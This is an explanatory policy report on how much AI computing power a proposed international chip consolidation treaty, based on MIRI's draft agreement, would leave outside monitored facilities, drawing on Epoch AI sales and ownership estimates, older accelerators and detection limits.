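# How much AI computing power a chip consolidation agreement would leave outside, and what could be trained on it

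## What would a chip consolidation regime collect, and what would it leave outside?

A chip consolidation regime is an international agreement that requires anyone who owns more than a set quantity of AI chips to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. No government has adopted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The draft is written for a coalition led by the United States and China, and aims to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

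A consolidation regime needs a lower limit, because inspectors cannot visit every owner of a gaming PC. Chips below the limit stay where they are, and inspectors will miss some chips above it. The remainder is all the computing power useful for AI training that stays outside the monitored facilities for either reason. If someone could train a dangerous model on the remainder in a few months, the limit is too high or the search for chips is too weak. The regime works as its drafters hope if that training would take decades.

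### Chips, operations and speed

Current AI models are neural networks, which are essentially very long lists of numbers called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them with the parameters, layer after layer. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced that error, adjusts all the parameters a little, and moves on to the next example. A large language model is trained on trillions of words this way.

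Almost all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a machine can calculate many entries of the resulting table at once. AI chips therefore have thousands of small arithmetic units, with fast memory close by to supply them with data. Many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do similar arithmetic for the pixels of a video game. An accelerator is a chip built for AI or scientific computing in data centers. A consumer GPU is a graphics card for a home computer, which can do the same arithmetic but has less memory and slower links to other chips.

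"Compute" can mean either hardware or an amount of calculation, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. FLOP counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is operations per second and measures the speed of a chip. A slow set of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) builds on this distinction. It uses "FLOP cap" for a limit on an actor's total operations over a period and "hardware cap" for a limit on the capacity of the machines. Researchers under a hardware cap can respond by running their machines longer. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters is a hardware cap, so it makes a training run of a given size take longer.

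Speed also depends on the number format. Chips commonly store each number in sixteen bits (FP16) or eight (FP8). Eight-bit numbers are less precise, but a chip that supports them can process more of them per second. The usual yardstick is the H100, an accelerator Nvidia released in 2022, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is any quantity of chips with the same peak speed as one H100, so an H100e figure depends on the formats being compared. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 and has no FP8 mode. It is worth 0.32 H100e when both chips use FP16, but only 0.16 when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 still uses FP16.

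A real training run falls short of its chips' peak speed because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and call their parameters "realistic but optimistic".

### Why inspectors would watch the large clusters

The case for controlling AI through its hardware rests on two observations in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The first is that frontier training needs enormous computing resources, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The second is that those resources sit in large clusters and data centers, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Anthony Aguirre's essay against developing superintelligence, *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), adds that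 anyone can copy a program across a border at almost no cost, whereas advanced chips are scarce and expensive. One company (ASML) makes the machines that print them, and one manufacturer (TSMC) produces the vast majority of the chips.

Large data centers are also easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers drawing more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size has unusually large cooling equipment for its building. At a tenth of the size, the equipment resembles that on the roof of a hospital or hotel, and the chance of detection drops sharply. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

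Since most AI chips sit in relatively few facilities, a regime that starts with the biggest sites would quickly collect most of the world's capacity. But the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, which is why Scher and colleagues say that monitoring new chips would not be enough. A regime could collect 99 percent of a very large stock and still leave a dangerous amount outside.

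### Where the MIRI draft draws its line

Under Article V of the draft, each country has 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every "covered chip cluster" on its territory. A large data center can stay in place and in private hands if it accepts monitoring. Owners of smaller sets might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

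A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more than the equivalent amount of memory. In FP16, that capacity is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues also express the limit in Total Processing Performance, a measure used in US export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. One H100 runs at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and sixteen of them score 253,184. Because operations on shorter numbers count for less, a chip that runs twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 gets the same score in both formats. It can still train nearly twice as fast in FP8, where a cluster exactly at the FP16 limit has a peak of about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

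Which chips belong to the same cluster? The draft contains three tests, and passing any one of them is enough:

- The chips are physically in the same place. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, form a covered cluster. Two such servers hold sixteen chips and stay just within the limit. On this wording a stockpile of unconnected chips in a warehouse would count too.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
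- The machines are "networked to perform workloads together", at whatever distance and over whatever connection.

The drafters chose 25 gigabits because they wanted a speed below that of the links inside AI data centers and above that of almost any internet connection to a home or an ordinary business, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). An earlier American reporting rule, since rescinded, also had a network clause, which Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes as applying to single data centers at 100 gigabits. The third test matters more than either number for how much computing power stays outside the regime, because it has no minimum speed or maximum distance. It covers any group of small clusters that cooperate on one training run, even over slow household lines, once their combined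 capacity passes 16 H100e.

The drafters considered private ownership, training time and enforcement in setting the limit at 16 H100e. A set of chips that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one. The drafters estimated that a training run on it would take a week to reach the size at which their agreement requires approval and two years to reach the size it forbids. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They write that a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but that finding one with fewer than 100 "may start to become quite difficult". They present 16 as a best guess and mention 8 H100e as a possible revision.

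The original definition, from November 2025, referred only to computing capacity. On April 9, 2026, MIRI announced that a set of chips would also count as covered if its accelerator memory exceeded 1,280 GB, the total for sixteen H100s with 80 GB each. MIRI added this limit to make the regime harder to evade by training across many small sites.

The amendment changes nothing for a set of H100s, because the capacity and memory limits both fall at sixteen chips. It does tighten the limit for older accelerators, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the capacity limit alone, fifty A100s would be exempt. The 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100, so the memory limit allows only sixteen of them, or about 5 H100e in FP16. This cuts the largest exempt set of that chip by two thirds. Where older chips are common, an estimate that assumes every small cluster holds 16 H100e would overstate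 the computing power left outside the agreement.

### Do old accelerators and gaming cards count as AI chips?

The draft fairly clearly covers older accelerators. It defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are those made on a 28-nanometer process or a finer one. That process dates from the early 2010s, so practically every accelerator still in use qualifies. Under Article V, a broken or decommissioned AI chip still counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

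Consumer GPUs are harder to classify. The definition begins with circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which gaming cards are not. But it then lists GPUs without qualification, and adds that hardware designed for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it, as they can with gaming cards. A bracketed note leaves the precise wording to an annex that does not exist yet. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. They say chips need monitoring if they could be set up to train or run AI and together exceed the limit. By that reading, a hall with several hundred high-end gaming cards is a covered cluster, but a single card in someone's home is not.

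Article VI makes it implausible that the agreement would fully cover consumer cards. It requires all newly produced AI chips to be tracked from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. Applying that rule to gaming cards would end their sale in shops, which the drafters plainly do not intend. They stress that the agreement should have little effect on hobbyists. The website notes for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for such a treaty, contain the same assurance that nobody would cross the line by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". The most coherent reading is that consumer cards count toward the 16 H100e threshold when someone gathers them in quantity, but are exempt from the controls on production and sale. Negotiators would have to write that into the annex.

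They would also have to settle a smaller ambiguity in the memory limit. The amended definition says "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation of it refers to high-bandwidth memory, a costly type that data-center accelerators have and gaming cards generally lack. If all memory on the card counts, 54 cards with 24 GB each are over the limit. If only high-bandwidth memory counts, gaming cards are generally subject only to the limit on speed.

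### Other proposals draw the line higher, and license the chips

Of the eight proposals for controlling AI hardware that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Three of the eight set a hardware threshold: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for preventing the development of superintelligence. The conversions to chip counts below divide by the H100's FP16 speed. If the thresholds refer to FP8 speed, the counts are half as large.

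| Proposal | Oversight begins at | In H100e (FP16) | Upper limit on speed | What oversight means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | none | Chips go into monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | 10^19 FLOP/s | Licensing |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Licensing |

Licensing lets owners keep their chips but controls how they may use them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the tools in *A Narrow Path* include licenses for developers, approval before a training run starts, a register of chip locations, and the ability to shut chips down. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies more on controls built into the chips. It describes accelerators with a cryptographic key that run for a metered amount of computation, then stop until the owner gets new permission. They connect only to other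 chips on an approved list.

Whether these two plans are more lenient than MIRI's depends on what they try to prevent. They would leave clusters six or sixty times as large without oversight, but they also tolerate training runs a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft does. A cluster just under Aguirre's hardware line, at 50 percent utilization, would need about sixty years to reach his training ceiling. Combining his hardware line with MIRI's view of which models are dangerous would produce a very leaky regime, because clusters under that line could train such models without oversight.

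Licensing through the chip also changes what stays outside, because it cannot easily cover chips without the security features it relies on. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older and general-purpose chips lack these features. Physical consolidation does not depend on them, so an inspector can lock up an old accelerator as easily as a new one.

### Four kinds of chips outside

The remainder consists of four classes of hardware, which differ in why they are outside and in how well anyone can count them.

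The regime would leave sub-threshold clusters outside by design. These are sets of accelerators at or below the limit, such as a server in a university laboratory, a pair of machines at a small company, or a single card in a workstation. The MIRI drafters also worry about "loose" chips that someone might assemble into a larger cluster. They would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100e. They would not have governments register every chip, because they do not expect many to be missing once authorities have cataloged the large clusters.

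Consumer GPUs are outside because they are spread over a great many homes. Each is weak by data-center standards, and research on enforcement has mostly set them aside. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis and leave open whether they could support a violation. Aguirre thinks the gap between AI hardware and consumer hardware is large enough for now that a compute limit would not affect most buyers. But he adds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year, and that the two kinds of chips may overlap significantly if this continues.

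Older accelerators need a separate class, even though the MIRI text covers large quantities of them. They are slower, so more of them fit into an exempt set. They also lack the security features that some monitoring methods depend on, which gives negotiators a reason to leave them out of a final agreement. Whether they belong in the remainder depends on the treaty, so the remainder has to be estimated both with and without them.

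The last class is chips that their owners should have declared and that nobody has found. Article V of the draft sets a 120-day deadline for all covered clusters, but in the appendix's planning tables, authorities register clusters of 10,000 H100e or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 only in year 2. The drafters therefore expect many small clusters to remain outside the regime for more than a year after the deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into making sure monitored chips are used only as allowed, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding hidden chips. They argue that finding hidden chips fails first as the relevant clusters get smaller.

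These classes overlap. A dozen A100s in a university basement are both older accelerators and a sub-threshold cluster, so adding the estimates for each class will count some chips twice.

Undeclared chips violate the agreement once the deadline passes. The rest of the remainder is lawful, but under the MIRI draft only while it stays dispersed. Article V lets owners keep small sets of chips where they are, provided they do not aggregate or network them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Ten thousand people with one graphics card each are within the rules. If they join their cards in a single training run, they create a covered cluster outside a monitored facility, and each of them is taking part in a violation. The remainder's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because nobody owns all of it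 and nobody may lawfully combine it into one machine.

### From a stock of chips to a training time

What matters is how long a prohibited training run would take on the part of the remainder that someone did manage to bring together. That time follows from one division:

**training time = compute needed / (H100e in the remainder × participation share × peak speed × utilization × pooling efficiency)**

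The compute needed is in FLOP and the terms in the denominator multiply to FLOP/s, so the result is in seconds. The H100e figure is the stock of chips, and the peak speed is that of one H100, which is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. Both figures must use the same number format. Participation share is the fraction of the stock that works on the run. Pooling efficiency is the useful work done by chips at separate sites divided by what the same chips would do in one data center. It is below 1 because the sites must keep exchanging results over slow connections.

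In a case from the draft, 1,000 H100e in one data center all take part and train in FP8 at 50 percent utilization, so participation share and pooling efficiency are both 1. The cluster performs about 10^18 operations per second and completes a run of 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days, the value Scher and colleagues give. If the same number of chips were scattered over many owners, with one in ten taking part and pooling losing half of the useful work (both numbers are illustrative), the run would take twenty times as long, or about 234 days.

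The factors differ between hardware classes. A gaming card reaches a different utilization from a rack of accelerators, and its owner has different reasons to join or stay away. It is therefore more accurate to calculate the useful speed of each class first and then add the results.

The training time is also uncertain. Peak speed is known, but the other five quantities are estimates, and their errors multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the training time could be wrong by a factor of 32 when all the errors push it in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of nearly 5, roughly the difference between one year and five. A single figure for the training time, without its range, would therefore be close to useless to a negotiator choosing where to set the limit.

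## How much computing power is in data-center AI chips, and how much in the older ones?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold data-center AI chips with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware, cost and capabilities of AI systems, keeps a public database of chip sales by maker, model and quarter. This database is the best starting point for estimating the stock of chips in the training-time formula. When it opened in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Those chips alone could draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

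Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100e by its peak speed in eight-bit formats, where the H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s. The choice of format doesn't change the ratio for most chips, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but it does for some of the older ones.

The stock has grown a good deal since then. According to Epoch AI, new capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The five largest makers shipped 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on the shares in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic that uses the same unit. If shipments then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they added about 5.7, 7.2 and 9.0 million H100e in the next three quarters, and the total passed 40 million around the end of September 2026.

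That last figure is an extrapolation, but it fits two later numbers in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about double their level nine months earlier. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, capacity rose from about 16 million H100e to about 42 million.

A different figure of 20 million appeared in the New York Times on July 29, 2026. The article, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, cites Epoch for about 20 million AI chips in data centers. This figure counts each chip once, including Nvidia's B300, which equals about 2.5 H100e.

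| Maker | Shipped in Q4 2025 (H100e, 8-bit) | Share | Main basis of Epoch's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | Supplier's revenue and modeled prices |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Estimated share of data-center revenue |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | A company disclosure |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Analysts' counts |

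Nvidia's share of everything sold since 2022 is similar, at over 60 percent by Epoch AI's January 2026 count.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue, using the steps described in its *Methodology*. Epoch takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for data-center computing, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and removes a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. It then divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts.

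The chip price is the method's least reliable input. For the second quarter of 2022, the method gives 226,000 A100s, or $2.7 billion in revenue at $12,000 each. But reported A100 prices ranged from $10,000 to $15,000. The same revenue would correspond to 272,000 chips at the lower price and 181,000 at the higher one.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a good check on the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It overestimated Hopper and underestimated Blackwell, possibly because Epoch assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Both estimates are within about 15 percent of Nvidia's figures, and these chips dominate the stock.

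Google designs its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch starts with Broadcom's AI revenue and subtracts sales of networking equipment and sales to other customers, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024. To estimate the price of a TPU, it adds up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies Broadcom's estimated margin. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500.

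Epoch bases Amazon's total mainly on the company's statement that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed" by February 2026. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because the firm's work is more detailed, and suggests that the government figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

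Most of Epoch's 90 percent ranges for a single chip in a single quarter span a factor of two, or about 1.5 in either direction. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel, so the total should be more accurate than its parts. Still, Epoch has made large corrections to its estimates for individual makers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 it raised the computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent. In March it cut its Trainium2 count from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure, which removed about 740,000 H100e, or 4 percent of the world stock. Epoch also leaves out several smaller makers, such as Intel, Cerebras and the in-house programs of Meta and Microsoft, and thinks their chips account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. A margin of 25 percent in either direction seems reasonable for the end-2025 total, which would put it between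 15 and 25 million H100e.

### Sold, delivered and running

Some chips that have been sold are not in use. Epoch aims to count chips at delivery, but for Nvidia it relies on revenue, which Nvidia may record when it sells to a server manufacturer, before any data center receives the hardware. Installation adds a further delay, which CoreWeave, a cloud company, put at about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" later that year.

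Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025 if chips start operating one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters. That leaves 4 to 8 million H100e sold but not yet running, at least as much computing power as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using combined.

A consolidation regime should start from the number of chips sold, because inspectors must account for every chip that exists, including those in warehouses and in transit. Electricity use and satellite images can at best reveal the chips that are running. The number sold will exceed the number found in operating data centers by millions of chips, and most of that gap will have an innocent explanation. The gap also grows with sales. At the extrapolated rates for 2026, a one-quarter lag between sale and operation would alone leave about 9 million H100e sold but not yet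 running.

### The A100 and its contemporaries

Older accelerators are a small part of this stock because sales have grown so fast. The chips in Epoch AI's table for 2022 and 2023, including the first 930,000 or so H100s, add up to 1.6 million H100e, or 8 percent of the end-2025 total.

The A100 is the most important of the older chips. Nvidia began shipping it in June 2020, and it was the company's main AI chip until late 2022. Epoch's quarterly figures from 2022 onward add up to 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, a version Nvidia made to comply with export rules for China. In FP16, an A100 peaks at 312 TFLOP/s and an H100 at about 990, so for a million A100s:

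**1,000,000 × 312 / 990 ≈ 315,000 H100e**

The 1.02 million chips in Epoch's count therefore come to about 320,000 H100e, or 1.6 percent of the end-2025 stock. If Epoch's errors are all in the same direction, the total could be as low as about 250,000 H100e or as high as about 420,000.

Epoch's eight-bit conversion gives the same ratio, but that is slightly misleading for training. The A100's eight-bit mode handles only integers, which are evenly spaced. Training produces values of very different sizes, many of them tiny, so it normally uses floating-point formats, which can represent them. Epoch's unit therefore counts a speed that the A100 can reach when running a finished model but not in a normal training run. Compared with H100s that train in FP8, a million A100s count as only 158,000 H100e.

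The table below compares older accelerators, with speeds given in FP16 or the similar 16-bit format that Google uses. Unit counts are sums of Epoch's quarterly estimates, and speeds and memory are from the makers' specifications. The last column shows how much computing power someone could keep in one place under the MIRI draft's 1,280 GB memory limit, if all memory on the chip counts toward it.

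| Chip | Units in Epoch's count | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | H100e per chip | H100e within 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | not counted | 21 | 16 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia V100 | not counted | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.13 | 10 or 5 |
| Nvidia T4 | not counted | 65 | 16 | 0.07 | 5 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1,020,000 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 0.32 | 10 or 5 |
| Google TPU v2 | not counted | 45 | 16 | 0.05 | 4 |
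| Google TPU v3 | not counted | 123 | 32 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Google TPU v4 | 263,000 | 275 | 32 | 0.28 | 11 |
| AMD MI250X | 45,000 | 383 | 128 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 320 | 64 | 0.32 | 6 |

With any of these older chips, an owner would hit the memory limit before reaching 16 H100e. The largest exempt set has between 2 and 11 H100e, depending on the chip model.

The TPU v4 and the MI250X are no faster in eight bits than in sixteen, so Epoch's eight-bit unit gives them half the values shown here. Huawei's 910B is in the table because it is about as fast as an A100 on paper, although Huawei sold most of the counted chips in 2024 and 2025. Its published 16-bit speed ranges from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s across versions, and 320 is the most common figure. Most analysts put its 2024 sales at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times reported 200,000.

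The counted chips total about 600,000 H100e in FP16. Amazon's first Trainium chips and its Inferentia line add between 40,000 and 190,000 H100e. The range is wide because estimates of their 2024 volume differ by a factor of five.

A treaty that exempted slow chips would leave out far more computing power than one that exempted old ones, because some newer chips are slow too. In 2024 and 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a heavily slowed-down chip for China, each worth only 0.15 H100e in Epoch's unit. Google bought about 2.4 million of its small TPU v5e chips, at 0.2 H100e each. Together, these two models would add nearly 700,000 H100e to the exempted total.

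### Sales before the count begins

Epoch's data start at the end of January 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google, and in 2024 for the other makers. The 20 million figure therefore excludes earlier sales, including every P100 and V100 sold before 2022 and the A100s sold in that chip's first 20 months.

In the 11 months of 2022 that Epoch covers, Nvidia sold about 66,000 A100s and A800s a month. At that rate, it would have sold 1.3 million chips, or 420,000 H100e, in the 20 months missing from Epoch's data. That is an upper estimate, because the business was still growing and actual sales were lower. Nvidia's annual reports show data-center revenue of $10.6 billion in the fiscal year to January 2022 and $15.0 billion in the next. Scaling Epoch's count by revenue gives about 540,000 A100s for the earlier year. With perhaps 200,000 more for the first months of production, the missing A100s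 come to around 230,000 H100e.

The P100, V100 and T4 add less. Over the four fiscal years to January 2020, Nvidia reported a total of under $9 billion in data-center revenue. If customers had spent all of it on V100s at $10,000 each, they would have bought 900,000 chips, or about 110,000 H100e. The T4 was much cheaper, so the total computing power would be somewhat higher if they had bought many T4s.

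Google's purchases of early TPUs are harder to estimate, since it sold none to outside customers and published no volumes. A million TPU v3s, which would be a large number for that period, would add 124,000 H100e.

Altogether, Epoch's total leaves out roughly half a million H100e. That is 2 or 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, well within the estimate's margin of error, and closer to 1 percent of the stock in late 2026. Epoch is right to treat the gap as unimportant for measuring the world total.

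Epoch's figures leave out a large share of the older chips, though. Adding the missing chips nearly doubles the total, from 600,000 H100e to a little over 1 million H100e in FP16. The total could be as low as about half a million if Epoch's counts are too high and most of the earliest chips are gone, or close to 2 million if early A100 sales were near the upper estimate and Google bought many TPUs. Even the low figure is more than 30,000 times the 16 H100e limit for a covered cluster.

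### What paper speed hides

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, but chips also differ in memory, link speed and software. Epoch AI calls it "an imperfect proxy" because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the parameter, its latest adjustment and some running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Holding that much data takes at least 14 A100s with 80 GB each, or 70 P100s or T4s with 16 GB each. The more chips share a model, the more time they spend exchanging data.

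Older chips also have slower links for that exchange. Within a server, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection lets a V100 send and receive 300 GB per second, an A100 600, and an H100 900. The T4 lacks this connection, so a large group of T4s is much worse for training than H100s with the same H100e total.

Arithmetic speed alone understates how useful an A100 is compared with an H100. The A100 has a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but two thirds of its chip-to-chip link speed, and the 80 GB version reads its memory at about 60 percent of the H100's rate. Its arithmetic units should therefore spend less of their time waiting for data. In work limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic, such as generating text with a finished model, an A100 may be worth closer to 0.6 H100e than 0.32.

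Older chips have a clearer disadvantage in energy use. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the A100 is slower and needs 1.8 times as much energy as the H100 for the same number of FP16 operations. The V100 needs about 3.4 times as much, and the P100 about 20 times. A large collection of old chips is therefore more expensive to run and easier to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable satellite detection is 10 megawatts, which would run roughly 10,000 H100s, or A100s with a total computing power of only about 5,500 H100e.

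### Resale and scrapping

Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its total. This barely affects the estimate of the world stock, because chips old enough to retire are such a small part of it. For the older generations, retirement is the largest source of uncertainty after the sales count.

Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely, which leaves it very uncertain how many A100s will still be in service at the end of 2026. If the chips last three years, practically all of them will be out of service by then, since the last ones in Epoch's count date from late 2023. If they last six years, only those from the second half of 2020 will be. Epoch thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, but calls the lifespan of AI hardware "a matter of controversy".

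There is little public evidence of where the A100s are now. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, counts 41,208 A100s in large clusters, compared with 460,904 deployed chips of the Hopper generation. Those totals equal 4 percent of Epoch's count for A100s and around 11 percent for Hopper chips. Most of the other A100s are probably in ordinary cloud data centers that the index does not cover, and some may have gone to new owners or recyclers.

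Reselling an old A100 makes more economic sense than scrapping it. Large cloud companies are often short of electricity, and Nvidia's B200 delivers about 2.7 times as much computing per watt as an A100, so replacing A100s with B200s gives them more computing from the same power. But a university or small company with spare power and little money can still make good use of a retired A100. Each such sale moves a chip from a large, easily monitored site to a smaller one. The P100 is more likely to be scrapped because it does so little computing for the electricity it uses.

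No sales-based method can measure the second-hand trade, because a resale brings the chip's maker no revenue. Epoch's figures would be the same whether operators had destroyed every retired A100 or sold them all to small buyers. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making the worst-case assumption that a chip still works until inspectors certify its destruction. Under that rule, the A100s alone, including those Nvidia sold before 2022, total about 550,000 H100e.

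## How much sits in small clusters or with owners nobody has identified?

Sales figures give the number of chips in the world, but not who has them or where they are. Three groups of chips are easy to confuse: those in clusters small enough to be exempt, those in larger clusters that outside researchers have not located, and those whose owners these researchers cannot identify. A university's eight-chip server is exempt, even if the university lists it on its website. A large cloud company may own millions of H100e at sites missing from every public database, but it knows where they are and can declare them. Only the exempt chips are certain to stay outside a consolidation regime. How many of the others stay outside depends on how fully owners declare their chips and how well inspectors find undeclared ones.

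### Tracing chips to their owners

The most useful ownership figures come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use them to estimate how much hardware could escape a search. Of the 20.2 million units sold by the end of 2025, they count 15.7 million with a known owning company. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, which include both known small companies and unknown owners.

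Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100e. The figures come from Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Owners*, which uses the same eight-bit unit as Epoch's sales data, and the total adds up in that unit. Epoch attributes 14.3 million H100e, or 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding its estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave (852,000) and for xAI (550,000) gives 15.7 million. There are fewer physical chips than H100e. If the 3.36 million H100e with other owners were all Nvidia B300s, for example, that would be only about 1.3 million chips.

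| Owner | H100e at end of 2025 (8-bit) | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| All other owners | 3.36 million | 16.5% |

Epoch AI works out these numbers from company accounts and does not trace individual chips. According to Epoch, Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch splits that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. For CoreWeave it converts disclosed power capacity into chips, and for xAI it uses estimates of what two data centers in Memphis contain. This gives a total for each company,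 but no list of sites or serial numbers.

Epoch calculates the 3.36 million by subtracting everyone else's holdings from the total, so any errors in those larger numbers carry over into it. If Epoch has overestimated the holdings of the five biggest owners by 10 percent, the true figure for other owners is 1.4 million H100e higher, an increase of more than 40 percent. If it has underestimated them by the same amount, the true figure is 1.4 million lower.

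Most of these other owners can probably be identified. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, as well as research organizations, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that buy their own hardware. It also lists "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States support, although companies own most of it. These projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The category even includes Tesla, which has disclosed that it owns 120,000 H100e.

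Epoch thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the unlisted Nvidia hardware, but it has no full breakdown. It reports that CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 have less than about 850,000 H100e between them. Subtracting them and Tesla from the unlisted hardware would leave at least 2.4 million H100e with still smaller clouds, clouds in other regions, businesses and research organizations. An inspector would have to contact a great many owners to account for it.

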